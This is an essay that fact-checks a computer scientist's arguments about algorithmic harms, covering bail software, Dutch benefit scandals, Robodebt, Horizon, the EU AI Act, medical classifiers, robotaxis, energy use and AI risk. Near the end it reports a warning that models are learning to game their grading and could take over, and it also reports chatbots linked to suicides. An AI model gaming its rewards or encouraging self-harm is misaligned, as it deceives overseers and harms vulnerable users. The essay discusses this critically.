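Baeza-Yates also cites the best-known evidence in favour of such software. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied almost 760,000 bail cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They simulated a policy in which a program ranks defendants by risk and the court jails those at the top. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear in court fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. The paper refers to these failures as "crime" because New York law told judges to consider only whether defendants would come back to court.

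Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers compared strict and lenient judges. Cases reach these judges more or less by chance, so the defendants released by lenient judges show how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. Some of the judges' mistakes were in clear-cut cases. They released 49% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and of those released, 56% failed to appear and 62% were arrested again.

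These gains are simulated, and a real court might not get them, because judges often override the software's recommendations. But the judges' errors look systematic. In a later study of the city's decisions, described in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that at least 32% of the judges made choices inconsistent with "expected utility maximization", which roughly means that no set of priorities combined with accurate beliefs about risk would explain those choices.

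Baeza-Yates likes to ask whether a biased algorithm is better than a noisy judge. He takes the distinction between bias and noise from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and noise is variation, as when the same judge treats similar cases differently on different days. On Baeza-Yates's slide of four dartboards, the biased thrower scores 140, the noisy one 100, and the one who is both scores 90. In 2024 he told developers that the question is a fallacy because algorithms are biased, while people are both biased and noisy.

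In the transcript published by PyCon DE, Baeza-Yates cites a famous paper on hungry judges in American courts, but the paper was about Israeli parole boards, whose approvals fell before meal breaks and recovered afterwards. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in each session, which could explain much of the pattern.

The dartboards also don't show whom the errors harm. When judgments are noisy, the errors are spread across different people, and an unlucky defendant may do better before another judge. A biased program used across a whole state makes the same mistake about the same kind of person every time. But a consistent error is easier to find and correct if someone can inspect the program. I think the comparison favours an open formula over an unaided judge, and gives much less support to a secret formula.

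### "Averaging people"

Baeza-Yates has a more basic objection to using other people's data to predict a person's behaviour, and it would apply even if the formula were open and accurate. "There is no science that says that we can average people", he told the developers. For example, a bank turns down a new graduate because young borrowers default more often, although this graduate might never miss a payment.

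This is wrong as a claim about science. Data about other people do predict behaviour better than chance, as the bail study shows, and any prediction about a person has to start from such data. A doctor prescribes a drug because it helped other patients, and insurers openly rely on data about other customers. A judge who thinks that young men with long records tend to reoffend is also generalising from other people, but from fewer cases and a less reliable memory of them than a statistical model uses.

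He can fairly ask when an average entitles someone to act against an individual. The answer depends partly on the consequences for that person. A careful young driver who pays a high premium loses some money, while a harmless defendant held in jail may lose a job and a home. The law sometimes forbids using an average even when it is accurate. Since December 2012, the European Union has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums, although women have fewer serious car accidents.

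Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a more careful case in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which Baeza-Yates recommends. Predictive optimization is their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They identify seven recurring flaws and examine eight systems, including COMPAS. The flaws include data that measure a proxy for the outcome, accuracy that differs between groups, and the difficulty of predicting social outcomes. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a program correctly predicts that a defendant will miss a hearing, the prediction doesn't help the court choose between jailing him and sending him a text message the day before.

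A defender of these systems can reply that judges share most of these flaws, since they also rely on arrests as a proxy and predict badly. I find this convincing against simply handing the decisions back to people, but less so against the flaw that concerns appeals. A judge has to hear the defendant, who may say something that no database contains. Software saves money largely by skipping that hearing, so an agency that restores it properly loses much of the saving.

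Baeza-Yates's strongest example is the grading of students during the pandemic. He recalls that when exam halls closed, officials predicted students' marks, and good students at weaker schools suffered. His account fits what happened in England in August 2020, when the regulator based grades largely on each school's past results and lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments. Officials had evidence about each student but let other students' results override it. The government dropped the system within days.

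### Two Dutch affairs

In his most dramatic case, from the Netherlands, Baeza-Yates conflates two separate affairs. In his account, the tax office built a system called SyRI to look for fraud among the poor and falsely accused 26,000 families. He says civil society groups sued, a court ruled the system illegal in 2020 and ordered compensation, and the government fell in January 2021.

The social affairs ministry's SyRI system linked records from many public bodies to find addresses where someone might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may fight fraud, but objected that it had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so nobody could check them. The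 government did not appeal. The ruling did not concern the 26,000 families and awarded no compensation.

The tax authority wrongly accused those families of cheating on childcare benefits. It often demanded back everything it had paid, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over an error as small as a missing signature. A self-learning model helped choose which applications officials should check, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, resigned as leader of the opposition Labour Party on 14 January 2021, and the cabinet resigned the next day.

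Baeza-Yates's slides of July 2026 still make this mix-up, putting the February 2020 SyRI ruling in a timeline headed "Predicting Fraud in Childcare Benefits". The mix-up also undermines his use of SyRI as an example of a system that nobody had authorised. He guesses that an engineer asked only a manager, but parliament had passed a law for SyRI, and the court struck down that law, which shows that authorisation isn't enough. The lesson of the benefits scandal is that a model can do its worst damage when it is used to carry out a harsh policy. Software helped choose the families, but officials and the law decided that they should lose everything over a small mistake.

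### Robodebt and Horizon

Two other scandals happened without AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme searched for people who had been overpaid welfare. Benefits there depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly figures, so the program divided those by 26. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The program would calculate that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight and send her a debt notice. She would then have to prove the debt wrong, perhaps with payslips from years before.

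Baeza-Yates puts the number of wrong debts at 470,000, the same number that the government agreed to refund in 2020. In November 2019, the government had conceded in court that a debt calculated by averaging a person's income over a year was unlawful.

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, showed shortfalls in the accounts of people who ran local branches. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 of them were convicted, mostly in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. Alan Bates, who led the campaign for justice, was never convicted. He won in the High Court in 2019 as one of 555 claimants. Baeza-Yates says that Bates won his case in 2021 with 38 others, but those 39 were the people whose convictions the Court of Appeal quashed that April. The High Court also found many bugs in Horizon, while Baeza-Yates blames a single memory fault. English courts had made matters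 worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office held most of the evidence.

### His objections to the AI Act

Baeza-Yates uses these cases to criticize the EU's AI Act. In his 2023 article he raised three objections to the draft, and he has repeated them since the Act became law. He thinks it should regulate sectors, such as health, whatever tools they use, instead of regulating a technology. He also objects that it sorts uses into risk categories, although risk is continuous, and that it doesn't cover software without AI. In a 2025 interview with Graells-Garrido in *De Beauchef a Silicon Valley*, he advised Chile's president not to copy the Act.

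The third objection is the strongest. The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Act lists deciding whether to grant or reclaim public benefits as a high-risk use, so the full set of duties would probably apply to a learned model like the Dutch one. None of them would apply to Robodebt, which did the same job with simple division, so an agency could avoid the Act by choosing a cruder method.

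His first objection is only partly right. The Act's high-risk list is largely organised by sector, including schools, hiring, policing and credit. Governments have long had special rules for cars, aircraft and nuclear power, although he told an audience at the Complexity Science Hub that the Act would be "the first time we would regulate the use of technology". He compares it to a law against hitting people with a hammer and says the law should forbid hitting them with anything, but most countries have both a general law against assault and a separate one for guns.

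The second objection is also a weak reason to do without categories. Blood alcohol is continuous, but drivers still need to know the limit before they set out. Companies likewise need to know in advance whether they must test and document a product. The US Food and Drug Administration, Baeza-Yates's model for approving risky systems, sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. He also tells developers that a program less than 80% confident should answer "I don't know", a threshold as arbitrary as any in the Act. His stronger objection is that companies assess most high-risk systems themselves, and he expects them to go easy on their own products.

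Software outside the Act is still regulated, although he called it "free of regulation" at the same talk. Article 22 of the GDPR, which he teaches in his lectures, covers automated decisions of any kind. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, people can still demand that a human step in, and can contest the result. A European Robodebt that sent out debts without a human check would fall under this article, however simple its arithmetic.

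The word "solely" weakens the rule. Officials reviewed the Dutch families' files and prosecutors took the postmasters to court, so people were involved in both cases. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on it. That ruling might cover some risk scores, but it would hardly have covered Horizon.

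General law eventually stopped SyRI and Robodebt and cleared many of the postmasters, which supports Baeza-Yates's wish for rules that don't depend on the technology. But this took years, and most of the damage had already been done. The AI Act is supposed to make developers look for problems before they start, and Baeza-Yates accepts that some regulation is better than none. The Act's bans already apply. Its high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

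## Human incompetence, machine errors and neglected costs

Baeza-Yates blames most software failures on the people who build and run the software. He calls this human incompetence, a term he uses very broadly. The abstract in SIGMOD's *Keynote Talks* (2024) even lists copyright violations and misinformation as types of it. The published version, *The Limitations of Data, Machine Learning and Us* (2024), more sensibly treats misinformation as a consequence. The term is most useful for technical mistakes that a competent builder would avoid.

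### Leaks, averages and "I don't know"

A model can do well on the data it was trained on by memorising it, so builders hold back some data for a test. Leakage is the mistake of letting information from the test data into the training. For example, if researchers duplicate the records of patients with a rare illness to balance their data, and then split it into training and test sets, copies of the same record end up in both. The model then seems to predict the illness when it has only memorised those records.

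Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered reviews that had found leakage or related errors. The reviews found such errors in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry papers and in all 62 radiology papers. They covered only fields where someone had already found problems, so the figures don't give a rate for science as a whole. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected several studies that predicted civil wars, the complex models did little better than old, simple ones, much as with COMPAS.

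Language models have the same problem. In February 2026 OpenAI said that a popular programming test had lost its value, partly because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

Even a clean test can mislead if the builder reports only an average. Baeza-Yates asks how anyone would know if a model with 83% accuracy were perfect on easy cases but only 50% accurate on hard ones. If easy cases are twice as common, the average is (2 × 100% + 50%)/3, or 83.3%. If there are only two possible answers, the model does no better on hard cases than a coin toss.

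His remedy is to let the model answer "I don't know". In 2024 he asked an audience of developers who had built a program that could do this, and he counted one person. In the example, a model that declined every hard case would always be right when it did answer. He compares such a model to a lift that works 99% of the time, which he would take only if he knew that it simply stops the other 1%. But the model must recognise which cases are hard, and his later experiments show how poorly it may do that.

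### Errors a person would not make

A non-human error is a mistake by a machine that a person would not make on the same input. Baeza-Yates and Marina Estévez-Almenzar illustrated this in 2022 with a program that sorts pictures of pets into 25 dog breeds and 12 cat breeds. It was right 93% of the time. Of its 241 errors, 233 confused two breeds of the same species, as people often do, and the other eight confused a cat with a dog.

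The low count of eight depended on the pictures used. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested a program on the same 37 breeds with 18,500 pictures from the web. Of its 4,280 errors, 1,843 (43%) confused cats with dogs. If the program had picked its wrong answers at random, the share would have been about 46%. So either it could barely tell cats from dogs in the pictures it got wrong, or some of the pictures were mislabelled.

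Their method leaves the original program unchanged and adds two small models. The first uses the probabilities that the program assigned to each breed to predict whether its answer is wrong. If so, the second predicts whether the species is wrong too. If both models predict an error, the system switches to the most likely breed of the other species. Errors between species fell by 7.7%.

The same method has a medical use, with benign and malignant in place of cat and dog. On 1,512 images of skin lesions, it reduced errors between the two groups, which the paper calls dangerous, from 220 to 145, or by 34.1%. The whole improvement came from false alarms, which fell from 153 to 75, while missed cancers rose from 67 to 70. The method did better on prostate tissue, where missed cancers fell from 136 to 115, even though about half of the answers that the first model flagged as wrong were right.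 A program that responded "I don't know" whenever an answer was flagged this way would discard many correct answers.

A second method, which Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) describe in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, aims at missed cancers directly. A program learns by adjusting itself to reduce a penalty for its errors. The researchers multiply the penalty by 5 when the program takes a benign case for cancer, and by 20 when it takes cancer for a benign case. Confusing two benign conditions, or two cancers, costs the usual amount. They compared the results with a standard training method that concentrates on difficult images:

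| Images and type of network | Cancers missed, standard | Cancers missed, new | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 39.4% | 18.2% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Breast, ResNet-50 | 3.0% | 2.4% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Prostate, ResNet-50 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 63.6% | 69.3% |
| Prostate, ViT-B16 | 10.7% | 0.8% | 71.1% | 57.8% |

The skin result is the most persuasive. Missed cancers fell from 121 to 56 while false alarms rose from 176 to 252, so each extra cancer found came with slightly more than one extra false alarm on average. Baeza-Yates once asked a doctor how many healthy people he would accept flagging to avoid missing one sick person, and the doctor said ten.

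The abstract leads with the 92.4% reduction in the last row of the table, where accuracy fell by 13 points. A program that calls almost everything cancer will miss few cancers. With a different set of penalties, this one missed only 3.6% of skin cancers but labelled most lesions malignant. The paper doesn't compare the method with an obvious alternative, training the program normally and flagging lesions at a lower estimated probability of cancer. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the new training adds. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates recommend the method only for sorting cases that an expert will then check.

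By this point, "non-human" has come to cover any error that crosses an important line, since dermatologists miss melanomas too, as the first of these papers partly admits. The older definition, an error a human wouldn't make, doesn't specify which human. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) found important differences between people's errors and those of two face recognition systems. But in another 2025 paper, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo warn that "human error" is rarely uniform. For medicine, the harm an error does is a better guide than whether a person would have made it. Baeza-Yates makes a similar point on his fellowship page at the Institute for Human Sciences in Vienna, where he proposes minimising harm instead of maximising success.

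### Driverless cars

The original idea of non-human error applies better to driving. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Baeza-Yates says any sober driver would have recognised her. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and it discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. A driver who sees something moving into the lane brakes without first deciding what it is, so this was a non-human error, though not quite the one he describes.

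People had also removed the safeguards. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking when its own software was driving, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. In the talk that PyCon DE transcribed, Baeza-Yates suggests that Uber escaped blame because it quickly settled with the family. But a private settlement can't stop a prosecution. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

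Waymo's cars, which carry passengers without a safety driver, have a far better record. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) that, by the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred them from freeways on 11 November, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

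As with bail software, one flaw can affect every place the program runs, in this case a whole fleet of cars. But the company can also stop every car within a day, which nobody can do with human drivers.

The crash figures don't directly show whether driverless cars will kill people who were in no danger before, as he worries. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people on some roads and driverless cars would injure 18. Perhaps none of the 18 would have been among the 100, but nobody could have named either group beforehand. If driverless cars lower everyone's risk, nobody faces more danger for the benefit of others, and his objection is much weaker. It remains strong if the risk falls for passengers but rises for, say, children on foot.

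In 2025, Kusano and other Waymo researchers reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists over an earlier 56.7 million miles. That largely answers him, although they didn't report children or old people separately. Even 270 million miles is too few for a firm comparison of deaths. About one person dies for every 80 million miles driven in the United States, so the human rate would mean only three or four deaths over that distance.

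### Energy and carbon

Under the ACM principles, builders should report their systems' emissions, and Baeza-Yates's figures show why better reporting would help. In 2024 he told the developers that training "a very small transformer model", the type of network behind chatbots, emits as much carbon as an average person does in 57 years. His July 2026 slides still carry the label "57 years".

He credits the figure to Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which took its data from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). Strubell and her colleagues estimated emissions of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is 57 times the average person's annual emissions of about 5 tonnes. But the estimate was for an automated search through many possible designs, which engineers do once, not for training one model.

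The estimate was also far too high. Google had run the search, and Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the company's records in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). They put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes, which is 88 times less and is below what one person emits in eight months. Strubell's team had assumed less efficient equipment than Google used and had not realised that the designs were tested on a small task during the search.

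Baeza-Yates would still be wrong to conclude that training produces little carbon dioxide. In 2024, Meta reported emissions of 8,930 tonnes for training the largest version of Llama 3.1, before counting its purchases of renewable energy. That is almost 1,800 years of an average person's emissions, so his figure is too high for the old case and far too low for newer ones.

His other comparison is out of date. In his slides he put ChatGPT at "10 times the cost of a search", and in 2024 he said it used 15 times the energy. The figure of ten usually comes from a 2023 estimate of about 3 watt-hours per chatbot query, compared with the 0.3 watt-hours that Google gave for a search in 2009. In February 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 watt-hours. That August Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini app. An ordinary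 question therefore uses about as much energy as a search did in 2009. Long tasks use much more. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft estimated in 2025 that a query needing 15 times as much text would use over 4 watt-hours.

Total electricity demand can be high even when each query uses little. In 2025 ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, the figure OpenAI's chief executive gave, they would use roughly 0.3 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity, and expected that to more than double by 2030. Simple chatbot questions account for a tiny part of this. Training, video, long-running agents and ordinary internet services make up much of the rest. Baeza-Yates similarly said in 2024 that daily use by huge numbers of people matters most, and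 wondered why critics look at ChatGPT and ignore TikTok and Instagram.

### Chatbots and the people who use them

In his slides, Baeza-Yates links 18 suicides, seven murders and two mass attacks to chatbots. The first case is a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after confiding in a chatbot. Their conversations lasted six weeks according to the slides and press reports, but six months according to Baeza-Yates's essay *¿Podemos contener a la inteligencia artificial generativa?* Another case is a 14-year-old boy in Florida, whose mother sued Character.AI. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided what caused his death.

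Saved conversations can show that a chatbot encouraged someone, which is reason enough to demand safeguards, but they can't show what the person would have done otherwise. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning. With so many people at risk, some deaths would follow chatbot use even if chatbots had no effect, so a count of cases can't show how many deaths chatbots contributed to.

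The evidence on lost skills is firmer because it comes from experiments. Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey for *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Baeza-Yates worries most about writing, because it requires thinking. In an interview with Martínez and Gutiérrez, *Ricardo Baeza-Yates, premio nacional de Ciencias Aplicadas y Tecnológicas 2024*, he compares writing to finding one's way without GPS.

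He told El Mercurio in September 2026 that half the planet can't use generative AI because they lack internet access or don't speak a widely spoken language, among other reasons (Grupo de Diarios América carries the interview). That looks somewhat high. About a quarter of the world is offline, and in 2024 he put the speakers of unsupported languages at 15%, so the two groups would total about 40% even if they didn't overlap. Still, billions of people lack a tool that their competitors have.

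### Which risks come first

In the interview with Martínez and Gutiérrez, Baeza-Yates calls mental health and disinformation perhaps the two most important harms of AI, leaving discrimination aside. In his 2023 essay, he writes that the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, are exaggerated. On a chart of risks in his July 2026 slides, AGI appears beside a 0, though that may only mark where the axis starts.

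In 2024 he told the developers "please don't believe in these existential threats" and cited Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who had said that the danger is not that AI destroys us but that it drives us insane. Lanier's view fits poorly with that advice because it also describes an existential threat. In the fuller quotation that Baeza-Yates gives in his own essay, Lanier fears that people will lose the understanding they need to survive and will die of insanity.

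Baeza-Yates is sceptical partly because he thinks models "don't reason", as he writes in his slides, and the essay describes ChatGPT as only predicting the next likely word. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

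Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how the model produces its words. So if reasoning means getting from premises to a new conclusion by valid steps, these proofs show that models reason, and the slide is wrong. They don't settle the question if reasoning requires conscious understanding.

His argument is stronger on everyday work. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and found that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reports that the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Yet two of them matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Models can evidently prove hard theorems and still lack the judgement of a good employee, so neither fact alone shows how dangerous they could become.

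The same month, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned in a speech of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Baeza-Yates similarly complains that builders optimise a proxy because they can't measure what they want, and one of his slides on language models cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. But he and Christiano disagree about how much power a system with this flaw could gain.

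Baeza-Yates has a good argument for putting present harms first. Investigators have counted the Dutch families, Australians with false debts and British postmasters who were harmed, whereas nobody can check a forecast of an AI takeover against past cases. The victims are also mostly poor. He told Zicari in 2022 that AI can be "a cluster bomb" whose benefits go to the rich, and he told El Mercurio that it is making a few people millionaires while the poorest suffer. Wealthy companies have good reason to prefer debating the distant future to debating compensation. Governments also know what would help with present harms, such as a right of appeal or a ban on secret formulas, while researchers still disagree about how to control a very capable model.

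That argument supports spending money and attention on known victims now. It doesn't show that the larger risk is close to zero, because a catastrophe that can happen only once has no victims to count beforehand. Baeza-Yates tells builders to consider how much damage an error can do, not just how rarely it occurs, which is why he won't get into a lift that works 99% of the time. His rule that a system's benefits must far exceed its dangers would apply to the developers of the most advanced models even if Christiano's three years turn out to be wrong.
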